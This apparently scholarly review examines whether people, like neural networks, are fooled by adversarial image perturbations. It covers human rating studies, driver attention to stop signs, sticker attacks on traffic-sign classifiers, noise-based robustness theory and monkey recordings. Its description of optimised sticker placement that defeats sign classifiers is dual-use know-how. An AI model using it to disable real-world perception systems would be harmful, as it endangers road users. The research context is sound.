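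### Pictures that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came across a similar effect while asking why networks trained to resist attacks still do badly on CIFAR-10, a simple benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The standard attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. Under attack, their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, a record at the time, and failed on the other 2,629.

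Three people then classified those 2,629 pictures, first in their attacked form and then in their clean form. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures on average, and at least 21% lower for each person. GPT-4, a vision-language model, also classified the attacked pictures and got 44.12% right.

The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid. The other 727 were invalid, meaning that they no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class. The researchers describe 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 284, as deceptive, because most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

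The study's estimate of human accuracy under attack, 90.46%, rests on an assumption. The raters never saw the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network classified correctly, so the researchers assumed that people would get all of those right. The estimate implies that the raters got about 1,675 of the remaining 2,629 right, or 64%:

(7,371 + 1,675) ÷ 10,000 = 90.46%.

This is best treated as an upper limit for these pictures, since people would surely miss a few of the 7,371. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that it also provides little evidence of how people would do against an attack aimed at them, because the program fitted every perturbation to the network.

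Another problem could make people look more vulnerable than they are. The network misclassified about 6% of the test pictures, or roughly 630, even without an attack, and the 2,629 failures presumably include them. Some of these pictures are probably hard for people too. The validity rule used only the answers to the attacked version, so a blurry speck that nobody could have recognised even before the attack could count as a picture that the attack had made invalid.

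The three raters were members of the research team and knew the purpose of the study, and three people are too few to represent adults in general. They saw the attacked pictures first, so they may have found the clean ones easier the second time. The study also lacked a control perturbation, but random perturbations are unlikely to explain the deceptive pictures, since they would rarely lead most of the raters and the network to the same wrong answer.

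*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an informal test of two more such pictures on a lecture audience in Lausanne. The pictures came from attacks on a classifier Fort had helped design, again with a limit of 8 grey levels. One attack had changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road", and the other from "sea" to "mountain". The audience chose from a short list of classes and overwhelmingly gave the same wrong answers as the classifier.

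Fort gives no count of the votes, and two selected pictures can't show how common the effect is. Most of the note is about how another group's attack could accidentally exceed its limit on changes to the picture. The group's program started each round from the previous round's altered picture instead of the original, so a limit of 8 grey levels could grow to 160 over 20 rounds. The group accepted the correction.

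### Was the person fooled, or did the picture change?

*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) shows a blocky 6 that becomes a 5 when one pixel changes. The two pictures differ by less than 1% in the Euclidean norm, and Kumar concludes that a minor perturbation can dramatically alter human perception.

That is true, but people who read the second picture as a 5 aren't making a mistake. Digits are conventional shapes, and the pixel was the only thing that made the first picture a 6. The example shows that a norm can be a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed. If the pixel goes from black to white, the change is actually large by the maximum norm.

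Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, set a criterion that rules out cases like this one. They argue that a human adversarial example should meet the same standard as one for a network, where an attacker can start with any picture and get any chosen answer by making a tiny change. Hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions do not count, because each depends on some special feature of the picture. For example, the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit does not show how to make people see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas.

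Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no tiny perturbation can make a person see a different object. They say they would "love to be proven wrong" and specify what a convincing demonstration would need. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues meets most of these requirements, but its perturbations are too large.

| Requirement | Gaziv and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|
| Works on an arbitrary picture | Random photographs from nine categories, and others from the internet and social media |
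| Researchers choose the wrong answer in advance | Yes, and people gave it about 60% of the time |
| Forced choice between the right answer and the target | Forced choice among nine categories |
| Viewing time of at least 100 to 200 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| Picture falls on the centre of the retina | Centred, but about 6 degrees wide, while the sharpest vision covers about 2 |
| No value changes by more than 0.01 | At a norm of 30, at least one value must change by 0.077 or more |

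A change of 0.01 is about 2.5 grey levels. In the closest test, by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations of 2 grey levels moved people's choices to only 52 out of 100. Wichmann and Geirhos give a plausible reason why no search is likely to do much better: people recognise objects mainly by their shape, and a tiny perturbation can't change an object's outline much. So the conjecture still stands. But the limit of 0.01 comes from what is enough to fool a standard network, and there is no obvious reason why a weakness in human vision should appear at the same size.

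There is a good case that people in the larger-budget experiments were fooled. By the convention described earlier, the label of the original photograph remains the right answer, so if a network that answers "crab" has made a mistake, a person who gives the same answer has too. It would be unfair to excuse the person because the picture looks like a crab, since that is also, in a sense, why the network gave its answer. The camera was also pointed at a dog, so a viewer who concludes that it was pointed at a crab is wrong about what was photographed.

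The controls support this view. Adding random noise of the same size, or moving the picture the same distance towards a real photograph of the target, had almost no effect. Only a computed search found the rare change that worked, as with adversarial perturbations of networks.

The opposing case begins with the idea that perturbations guided by a robust-trained model work by adding visible signs of another object. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which compares perturbations computed on models of particular human brain regions, is consistent with this. Perturbations from robust-trained models changed the pictures in ways that made sense to a viewer and matched what each region responds to, while those from even the most robust standard model left the pictures looking unchanged. The perturbations for robust-trained models also had to be much larger. The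 study proposes using these pictures in future experiments on people, so it is not evidence about human answers.

If the program has in effect drawn a crab over the dog, a viewer who sees a crab is seeing the picture correctly, just as they would be if an artist had painted the crab there. Bartoldson and colleagues take this view when they call such pictures invalid and propose removing them from the benchmark. Removing them raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

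The finding about viewing time also favours this side, though not decisively. A mistake made in haste usually disappears when the viewer looks again, and these answers hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds. But some errors persist however long the viewer looks. In many illusions, two equal lines look unequal, and we call this an error because we can measure the lines. An altered photograph can be checked only against the original, and the two sides disagree about whether the original still determines the correct answer.

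If most careful viewers say that an altered photo of a dog looks like a crab, it is hard to see what could make them wrong about how it looks, though they would be wrong to say that a crab was in front of the camera. The experiments asked which category best described the picture, so they show that a fairly small, computed change can control what most people report seeing. That is surprising, but it doesn't show that people would believe a false report about a real scene, especially if they noticed that somebody had altered the picture.

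In a follow-up experiment, researchers could narrow the disagreement by asking people to describe the altered pictures in their own words, say whether anything had been added, and then say what the original showed. Viewers who answered "a dog that somebody has made to look like a crab" would not have been fooled in either sense. If viewers confidently described an ordinary crab, that would support the first case much more strongly.

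### Pictures that divide the networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust-trained networks see roughly as people do, as their success as guides might suggest. The test used pictures designed to make such networks disagree. The researchers paired four leading robust-trained networks in all six possible ways and gave each network in a pair a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A program then searched for a single picture that each network would confidently assign to its own target.

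An image generator produced every picture from scratch, so these were not small changes to photographs. The search adjusted the generator's inputs, which kept the results looking more or less like objects. The researchers made 1,008 pictures, and ten people judged each one. The 60 participants chose between the two targets for each picture they saw, with no time limit.

Each network's answers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. The majority answer of the other nine people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice close to 50% of the time.

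The design guarantees the average of 50%, so that figure alone doesn't show that the networks differ from people. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. Individual networks could still score well above or below 50%. If one of the four had placed the boundary between categories where people do, it could have matched their choices about 86% of the time, and the others would have scored lower. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated human answers. The more informative result is that none of the four stood out as the closest match to people.

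Networks that the search had not targeted give a fairer estimate of the general gap between networks and people. On pictures made to divide other networks, the same four networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust-trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, averaged 67.3%, while two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. The networks therefore resemble people to some extent, but much less than people resemble each other. Among the 17, networks that scored higher on the standard robustness test did not agree with people more often.

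These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable close to ordinary photographs, and this seems to make it sensitive to some of the same features as people. But it doesn't directly constrain the network's answers to pictures far from any photograph, as the generator's pictures often are. A network can therefore be good enough to guide a search from a picture of a dog to one that most people call a crab, and still put the boundary between lions and race cars in a very different place than people do.

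The 2023 experiment may also have underestimated how easily people can be swayed, because the model used to design the changes was an imperfect guide to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, since a better model might find smaller changes that work, or changes that work on more people. Reznik and colleagues suggest that each person may also have weaknesses of their own, much as each network did. Finding them would require fitting a perturbation to one observer, which is difficult because the same person may give a different answer to the same picture a minute later.

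## When do adult drivers miss or misread a stop sign?

Adults sometimes drive past a clean sign in plain view because they don't look at it, or look at it without noticing it. In one simulator experiment, ten of twelve drivers showed no response to a new give-way sign on a road they knew. There is much less evidence that drivers mistake one sign for another. One engineering paper claims that damage to signs often impairs human drivers too, but gives no measurements to support this.

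In the experiments on adults described so far, participants looked at a picture and answered questions about it. A driver first has to find the sign while steering and watching traffic, which makes other kinds of failure possible.

### Four ways to drive past a stop sign

When a car crosses a junction without stopping at the sign, an observer on the pavement can't tell why. A researcher with an eye tracker and a few questions for the driver could distinguish four cases.

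| What went wrong | What the eye tracker records | What the driver says the sign was |
|---|---|---|
| She did not look at it | No glance at the sign | "What sign?" |
| She looked without registering it | A glance, often a short one | "What sign?" |
| She misread it | A glance | A different sign |
| She read it and did not obey | A glance | A stop sign |

Psychologists call the second case inattentional blindness if the driver overlooked something unexpected, and change blindness if she failed to notice a change. The last case includes drivers who see an empty road, slow down and roll across the line.

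A driver who misreads a stop sign makes a mistake like that of the 2017 classifiers, but a driver who overlooks one does not, because the classifiers received images already cropped to the sign. A detector that misses a stop sign affects the car in the same way as a driver who overlooks one, but the detector processes the whole image every time, while a driver sees fine detail only where she is looking.

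Crash statistics tend to group drivers who never looked at a sign with drivers who looked but didn't notice it. *Does Familiarity breed inattention?* (Charlton and Starkey, 2012) cites official figures that link inattention and poor observation to nearly half of all injury crashes in New Zealand, and that category could include both kinds of driver.

### Where drivers look

*What controls attention in natural environments?* (Shinoda, Hayhoe and Shrivastava, 2001) tested how well drivers in a virtual environment detected stop signs that were visible only for limited periods. Detection depended heavily on the instructions drivers were given and on the sign's surroundings. The researchers concluded that drivers have to search actively for signs, and that how often they search depends on what they have learned about where signs are likely to be.

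*Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reports that participants in the experiment drove an urban route with instructions to look for stop signs, and about 45% of their fixations fell near junctions. They were more likely to detect a stop sign near a junction than one in the middle of a block. This difference in detection is better evidence that drivers look where they expect signs than the 45% figure is, because a driver who spent 45% of the trip near junctions could produce that figure without any preference for looking there.

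A driver's chance of seeing a stop sign can depend heavily on how often she checks the roadside. Suppose she checks every five seconds in the middle of a block and every two seconds near a junction. If a sign is visible for two seconds, she has a 40% chance of seeing it mid-block and is certain to see it near a junction, even though it is equally legible in both places.

Most real stop signs stay in view longer than that. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who can see a sign from 300 feet away has nearly seven seconds to look at it. The experiment therefore better represents a sign behind a parked van or an overhanging branch than one on an open corner.

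A stop sign's colour and shape may not be enough to attract the eye of a driver who isn't searching for it. Many models of eye movements calculate how much each part of a scene differs from its surroundings in brightness, colour and the direction of its edges, and predict that people will look at the parts that differ most. Tatler and colleagues review how well such models do. Given one spot in a photograph where a person looked and one where she did not, the models typically give the first a higher score about 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

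The models predict gaze less accurately when people have a task. When people walked around one virtual environment, avoiding some objects and bumping into others, only 15% of their fixations fell on the background, whereas a model of this kind predicted more than 70%. According to the review, a sudden movement or the abrupt appearance of an object can still attract attention. A stop sign does neither, since it grows slowly larger as the car approaches.

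### New signs on a familiar road

*Do familiarity and expectations change perception?* (Martens and Fox, 2007) studied what happens when drivers already know what to expect. Participants repeatedly drove the same route in a simple simulator while a camera recorded their eyes. As they got to know the route, they glanced at its signs more briefly but remembered them better. On the last drive, the researchers took away the drivers' right of way at one junction by putting up a different sign and adding give-way markings to the road.

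The drivers glanced at the new sign, but only two of the twelve responded, both after crossing the markings. With so few people, the true response rate could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 50%. Even a rate near 50% would be worrying at a real junction.

These drivers may have failed to register the new sign or misread it as the old one, since their behaviour fits both explanations. Stopping the simulator just after the junction and asking each driver which sign she had passed would help distinguish the two. A driver who confidently named the old sign would have made an error somewhat like a classifier's, though it would come from her memory of the road. Some of the production cars described earlier also behaved as if a sign were still in place after the researchers had removed it.

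Familiarity may not be the whole cause. In *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving*, Martens describes a second experiment, in a more advanced simulator, in which an ordinary road became a no-entry road after 19 drives. Some drivers still entered it. But drivers also entered the road when it was marked no-entry on their first drive, so Martens attributes the errors to expectations created by the road's design. An extra yellow sign announcing the change reduced the errors, but only a spoken warning inside the car eliminated them.

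The shorter glances also occur outside simulators. Martens reports a comparison in which 28 people either drove an 18-kilometre route on real roads or watched it on video, twelve times over three days. They spent less time glancing at objects along the route from day to day.

People who look at a sign only briefly are also more likely to miss a change to it. In Martens's *Change detection in traffic*, 131 people watched films of six drives around a block, looking for a traffic-related change between one drive and the next. In the sixth film, one traffic sign had been replaced with another. People who looked at the signs for longer were more likely to notice. This doesn't prove that looking longer improves detection, since people may also look longer because they have noticed something odd. Some participants missed the change even though, unlike ordinary drivers, they knew to look for one.

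### Three months on the same road

The New Zealand experiment by Charlton and Starkey followed drivers for longer. They recruited 29 people to drive a simulated 24-kilometre road in 20 sessions over about three months, sitting in a real car in front of a wide screen. A comparison group of 30 came for one session. Both groups had to sound the horn and name whatever seemed interesting, unusual or hazardous, as well as any Volkswagen Beetle.

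In three of the sessions, the researchers changed the road without telling anybody. The table shows how many of the regular drivers reported each change.

| Change | Session 3 | Session 12 | Session 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warning sign | 41% | 35% | 21% |
| Centre line missing for 160 metres | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Edge line missing for 160 metres | 48% | 69% | 83% |
| Three white dots across the lane | 21% | 23% | 29% |

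The warning sign was different each time (horse riders, then children, then pedestrians), so part of the fall in the first row could be due to the signs themselves. The comparison group provides a better test because it drove the same version of the road as the regular drivers in session 19. In that group, 19 of 30 people (63%) reported the pedestrian sign, compared with 5 of 24 regular drivers (21%), a difference too large to be due to chance.

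In another change, closer to altered lettering, the researchers replaced the English wording on a prominent direction sign with German. The regular drivers reported this only twice in all the sessions, and three of the 30 newcomers reported it. Evidently, adults who can read don't always read the signs they pass, just as the pre-readers overlooked wrong letters in a familiar logo. However, the drivers didn't need the direction sign, because they already knew where the road went.

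As the drivers grew familiar with the road, they became better at noticing missing road markings, and in the second half of the experiment they spotted the Beetles from farther away, so familiarity did not make them less observant in general. By the fifth or sixth session, some said they drove "on autopilot". Charlton and Starkey suggest that an unconscious process keeps comparing the road with what the driver remembers, and that practice tunes this process to things that matter for the task, such as lane markings, rather than to most signs.

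These figures probably overstate how much drivers failed to see. A driver might have noticed a sign about horses but not thought it worth sounding the horn, especially after weeks of reporting things on the same road. None of the new signs required drivers to stop, so the results cannot show how often they would have missed a stop sign.

Tatler and colleagues cite an experiment that seems to suggest the opposite effect of familiarity. After several minutes in a virtual environment, people looked more at objects that had changed. Both findings can be true, because looking at a changed object, as the Dutch drivers did with the new give-way sign, doesn't guarantee noticing the change.

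Drivers may also miss a stop sign because they are thinking about something else. Charlton and Starkey cite Lee, Lee and Boyle (2007), who found that demanding mental tasks unrelated to driving made people less sensitive to changes in the scene, whether or not the changes mattered for safety. The distraction caused these misses, not the appearance of what the drivers missed. The experiment used a driving simulator and did not track the drivers' eyes, so it cannot show whether they were looking elsewhere or looking without registering what they saw.

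### Dirt, graffiti and stickers

The failures described so far happened with undamaged signs. Damage ought to make things worse. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues write that changes to signs from ageing, vandalism, stickers, paint and adversarial attacks often lead to bad detection "even by human drivers".

The paper tested eleven networks and no people. The citations nearest the claim are attached to the words "adversarial attacks", and their titles are all about fooling machines. One is an early version of the 2017 stop-sign paper, which had no human participants either. The claim is surely true of the worst damage on the list, since nobody can read a sign that is painted over or knocked flat, but it is a guess for a few stickers.

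The experiments on networks help show which stickers could matter to a person. Bayzidi and colleagues used a program to choose where to put ordinary stickers, then filmed the signs from a moving car. The networks' accuracy fell to under 1% on a 30 km/h sign but stayed at 100% on a stop sign. On the speed-limit sign, the stickers covered the digit 3, which is the only thing that distinguishes it from a sign for 20 or 80. A driver couldn't read a covered digit either, though she could say so and guess the limit from the kind of road. A stop sign doesn't depend on any single part, because its outline, colour and word all identify it.

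The effect of stickers on the networks depended heavily on placement. Up to five stickers placed at random, covering as much as a fifth of the sign, did little harm. To measure the effect on people, researchers could drive participants towards clean, dirty, faded and stickered signs, and record how far away each person was when they named the sign correctly. They would also need signs with the same area of sticker in different places. Even if everyone named the sign correctly, a sticker might shorten that distance, which would matter on a fast road.

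### Differences in eyesight and experience

The distance at which a driver can read a sign depends on her eyesight. On a standard eye chart, a person with normal (20/20) vision can just read a letter that spans 5 minutes of arc, or a twelfth of a degree. A person with 20/40 vision needs letters twice as large. If the letters on a stop sign are 10 inches tall, a driver with 20/20 vision can read them from about 570 feet, and a driver with 20/40 vision from about 290 feet.

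To see whether that is far enough, suppose that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then loses 11 feet per second of speed every second. For a speed of v feet per second, she needs

stopping distance = 2.5v + v² ÷ 22.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Can a driver with 20/40 vision read STOP in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | About 200 feet | Yes |
| 40 mph | About 300 feet | Barely too late |
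| 55 mph | About 500 feet | No |

At 55 miles per hour, the driver with weaker eyesight has to start braking before she can read the word. She must rely on the red octagon, its position at the roadside or an earlier warning sign, much like a child who cannot read. Small stickers on the letters would then make little difference to her, but mud that hid the outline could delay her braking. The calculation may overestimate the distance at which she can read the word, because eye charts use black letters on a bright white background and the person reading them is sitting still.

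As a stop sign's red paint fades, the contrast between the white letters and the background falls. One common measure of contrast is the difference between the amounts of light the two surfaces reflect, divided by their sum. If the letters reflect 80% of the light and the red paint 10%, the contrast is 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78. If the paint fades until it reflects 40%, the contrast falls to 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33. A person with good contrast sensitivity, the ability to tell similar shades apart, could still read the letters easily by day, but someone with poor contrast sensitivity, which often comes with age or cataracts, would be more likely to struggle, particularly at dusk or in fog.

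Drivers with red-green colour deficiency may find a stop sign harder to pick out against green leaves. They can still recognise it by its octagonal shape, white border and the word "STOP", so they are unlikely to mistake an unaltered sign for a different one. But if stickers hide the outline, they have fewer cues left than drivers with typical colour vision.

Night affects how stickers look as well as how well drivers see. The face of a road sign reflects headlight beams back towards the car, but ordinary paper and vinyl do this poorly, so a white sticker that is bright by day can look like a dark patch at night. Bayzidi and colleagues note that they did not test different printing materials, and a daytime experiment on people would not show this effect either.

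Charlton and Starkey cite research by Borowsky, Shinar and Parmet (2008) in which experienced drivers were less likely to detect important signs in unusual locations, presumably because years of practice had taught them not to look there.

Unfamiliar foreign designs are one of the more plausible reasons a careful adult might misread a clean stop sign. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down. An American visitor who can't read the Japanese word on it could easily take it for a yield sign, which has the same shape in the United States. She would see the sign clearly but misread it because she had learned a different set of signs. She would have less trouble in Quebec, where the word is often ARRÊT but the sign is still a red octagon.

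### How the setting helps and misleads

Drivers rarely have to identify a sign from its face alone. They can also see a junction ahead, a line across the road and perhaps another car waiting, and they may remember stopping there before. With these cues, they can recognise a stop sign even when snow covers almost all of it.

A driver could reasonably take the same glimpse for a stop sign in one place and an advertisement in another. Suppose she glimpses something red and roughly round, and that such a glimpse is twice as likely if the object is a stop sign as if it is something else. At the end of a side road, she might already think a stop sign three times as likely as anything else. Multiplying the two gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. In the middle of a block, where she might start from odds of 1 to 20, the same glimpse raises them only to 1 to 10, or about 9%.

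Knowing the route helps with a stickered stop sign because the stickers don't change what the driver should do. She will stop out of habit even if she pays no attention to the sign's face. The danger for her is a new stop sign, even a clean one, at a junction where she has always had priority, as it was for the drivers who ignored the new give-way sign.

The setting can also mislead a driver who has never been there before. Mackie Research's *Reducing ‘Failed to Detect’ Crashes at Rural Crossroads* (2024) analysed New Zealand crash reports and found that in nearly a third of crashes at rural crossroads, the driver who should have given way appears not to have detected the crossroads. Such crashes were much more common at crossroads than at other junctions. One likely reason is that the road visibly continues on the far side of a crossroads, so it can look uninterrupted from a distance, whereas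 a driver approaching a T-junction can see that her road ends.

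## Why are people vulnerable to some alterations and protected from others?

People and networks both make mistakes on noisy pictures. When a network makes a few such mistakes, a computed change far smaller than the noise would usually cause one too. We don't know whether this holds for people, because their answers vary from moment to moment and nobody can compute the most harmful change for a human brain. Recordings from monkeys suggest that some groups of cells in the visual system are about as easy to disturb as the units of a network trained to be robust.

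### Errors in noise and errors close by

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect adversarial perturbations, given how networks perform on noisy pictures. They treat a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's answer changes.

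Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the clean picture. Random noise now shifts every pixel value by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it, and that part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. Therefore

error rate = Φ(−r/σ),

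where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An error rate of 1% corresponds to r/σ = 2.33.

Pictures like those in the dog-and-crab experiment have 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.1, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy pictures wrong, the boundary is only 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary needs a change nearly 170 times shorter than the noise. Spread evenly, this change would alter each value by about 0.15 of a grey level, compared with about 25 for the noise.

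The number of pixels creates this gap. For 32-by-32 colour pictures, the same noise has a length of 5.54, only 24 times the distance to the boundary. If a picture had just three values, the noise would typically be shorter than that distance.

Ford and colleagues tested, on several networks, the assumption that the boundary is flat near the clean picture. They measured how much noise it took to make a network fail 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. Most errors were at roughly the distance a flat boundary would predict. For example, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. A flat boundary would put such an error at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. A robust-trained network for handwritten digits was an exception. It resisted small perturbations, but in one test with heavy noise it got 78.2% right,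 compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

For the noisy pictures themselves, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes the assumption unnecessary. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, that distance is again 0.23. The theorem holds for errors of any shape. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps the typical noisy copy as far from an error as possible.

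The theorem doesn't guarantee that the clean picture is close to an error. A classifier could be right about every picture within 38.96 of the clean one and wrong about every picture farther away. The lengths of the noise cluster so tightly around 38.8 that only about 1% of noisy copies would fall beyond 38.96 and be errors. The nearest error would be 0.16 from a typical noisy copy but 38.96 from the clean picture.

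*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) found that, on an artificial data set, the only way to reduce adversarial examples was to make fewer ordinary mistakes, but warned that real data may be more complicated. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives limits on robustness that apply even to classifiers with no errors on ordinary test examples. So a network or person that classifies every clean photograph correctly may still misclassify slightly altered versions.

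### Does the argument apply to people?

If the formula applies directly to people, a tiny change to an image should be enough to make them answer wrongly. In the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, random noise with a norm of 30, or a σ of about 0.077, raised the rate of wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. If the noise alone made 2% of answers wrong and the boundary were flat, the boundary would lie about 0.16 away, which is a tenth of a grey level per value. But a computed change had to reach a norm of about 9 before even 10% of answers named the target. Either the argument fails for people, or nobody has found the direction in which such a small change would work.

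The argument could fail because people's responses vary. It needs a fixed set of pictures that the observer gets wrong. An error rate of 1% might mean that a person always misreads the same one picture in a hundred, or that she misreads every picture one time in a hundred because her attention lapses or her finger slips. In the second case she reliably misreads none of them, so the error rate can't be used to estimate how near a reliably misread picture might be. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to show the same noisy pictures to the same person many times.

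Brain responses to the same picture also vary. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) counted a recording site in a monkey's brain as reliable if its responses to two showings of the same pictures had a correlation of at least 0.3. Identical responses would have a correlation of 1.

The eye also does not pass on every pixel difference to the brain. This alone doesn't defeat the argument, because the formula treats the eye and brain as one system that turns a picture into an answer. But blur in the eye averages out much of the noise, so people make fewer errors, and a lower error rate means the boundary is farther away. Any nearby errors must also come from changes that the eye can register.

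Even if people misclassify some pictures that are close to ordinary ones, these may not be the pictures that a network misclassifies. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular, so a step of length 1 along one typically moves the picture only about 1/388 along the other. A perturbation could therefore move a picture across a network's decision boundary while bringing it hardly any closer to a person's. However, Veerabadran and colleagues found that faint perturbations made for networks slightly bias people's choices, so the directions that affect networks and people are at least slightly related.

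### What could protect people

People's reliance on shape probably partly protects them from faint perturbations. Other features of ordinary vision may also help, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Possible protection | How it could work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited acuity | The eye loses very fine patterns | Indirect, from models of monkey vision |
| Repeated glances | A pattern that misleads one glance may fail at the next | Indirect and mixed, from monkeys and a model |
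| Movement | The pattern changes size and position as the viewer moves | Some from machines; plausible for people |
| Context | The surroundings indicate what the object is | Good for finding road signs; the perturbation experiments used isolated pictures |
| Time for feedback | Later brain areas send back signals that correct a first impression | Extra time helps against some perturbations, but feedback may not be the reason |

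Poor acuity can hide a fine pattern but not a sticker, as the toy classifier from the beginning shows. The change (4, −4, 4, −4) flipped the classifier's answer, but an eye that registered only the average of the four pixels would miss it, because the rises cancel the falls. A sticker is more like the change (0, 0, 60, 0), which the same eye would register because it raises the average by 15.

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency* compares networks with recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It suggests that the visual system resists tiny perturbations partly by not encoding fine detail. Because it compares models with neurons, it can't show how many errors people avoid this way.

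Acuity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 50 people saw pairs of pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. When one picture carried a perturbation with a norm of 1, designed to disturb cells in a monkey's brain, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet cells at a late stage of the monkey's visual system responded to changes of that size, so its eye must have passed them on. The experiment compares people with monkeys, and the people used their own screens, but it suggests that a change can reach the brain even when it is too faint to notice.

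To approximate repeated glances, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues cut photographs of scenes into eight parts and showed a monkey each part for 180 milliseconds, about as long as a natural glance. Each part had its own perturbation, and these perturbations changed the activity of the monkey's brain cells about as much as they did with unrelated pictures. Successive glances therefore gave no obvious protection. However, the researchers' model predicted that one fixed perturbation, added to every picture, would generally have no net effect.

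A sticker can't change between glances, so this prediction gives some reason to think that looking again helps. But a second look may not help against a sticker designed to work from many views, like the ones Eykholt and colleagues made to fool neural networks.

The monkey recordings also suggest that repeated glances may remove random mistakes but keep those that an attacker pushes in the same direction each time. The perturbations had unintended side effects, which differed from picture to picture and partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged over several pictures. The intended effect did not cancel, so averaging raised the ratio of intended to unintended effect from 2.6 to 4.9. This limit on repeated glances would fit the finding that people's answers to strongly perturbed pictures hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

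The role of feedback is harder to isolate. Masking an image may cut feedback short, which could explain why perturbations made for ordinary networks cause more errors when people have little time. But a short view also gives the brain less information. If feedback corrects a false first impression, cells should first respond as if to the wrong object and then recover. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) found no consistent evidence of this in monkeys. However, its perturbations, computed on 14 networks, barely affected the cells at any stage, so there may have been nothing to correct.

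### Attacking a network and attacking a person

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute its gradient, a list of how much the network's score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. For a 224 × 224 colour image, one backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 entries. Nobody can compute such a list for a person. Measuring it one pixel value at a time would take at least 150,528 questions for each step of the attack, and the effect of each change would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in the person's answers.

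Some search methods don't need a gradient. Reznik and colleagues used one to make the pictures that divided their networks. Their program used only the networks' scores and tried 22 candidate pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, or 11,000 candidates. A person judging one candidate every two seconds would need about six hours to judge that many. The person would also give a choice rather than an exact score, so each answer would contain less information.

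Researchers usually compute perturbations on a substitute model, and the results depend on how good the substitute is. Gaziv and colleagues made their 2023 pictures without data on human answers. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* reports that perturbations from robust-trained models of the brain reliably transferred to other models, especially robust-trained ones.

After each day of recording, Guo and colleagues improved their substitute model by refitting it to the monkey's responses, then used it to compute new perturbations. For perturbations with a norm of 1, the effect was 2.7 times larger on the sixth day than on the second. If they had stopped on the second day, they would have concluded that the cells were much more robust.

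The short list of known human errors is not proof that few exist. The networks that Reznik and colleagues tested looked more human-like on pictures made to fool other networks than on pictures made to fool them. The experiments on people described so far resemble the easier of those tests, because nobody fitted the pictures to the individual viewer. Weak attacks are not evidence that many hidden errors exist either, so the number remains unknown.

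### Recordings from the monkey brain

Guo and colleagues recorded from a small group of cells at each of 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system where cells respond to complex things such as faces and objects. For each site, they looked for the largest change in response that a perturbation of a given norm could cause, and divided it by how much the site's response usually varied across ordinary pictures.

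On this measure, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two robust-trained networks. The monkey's figure is a lower bound, because the researchers attacked the networks directly but attacked the monkey's brain through a substitute. This is strong evidence against the idea that primate vision is stable because each part of it is unusually robust.

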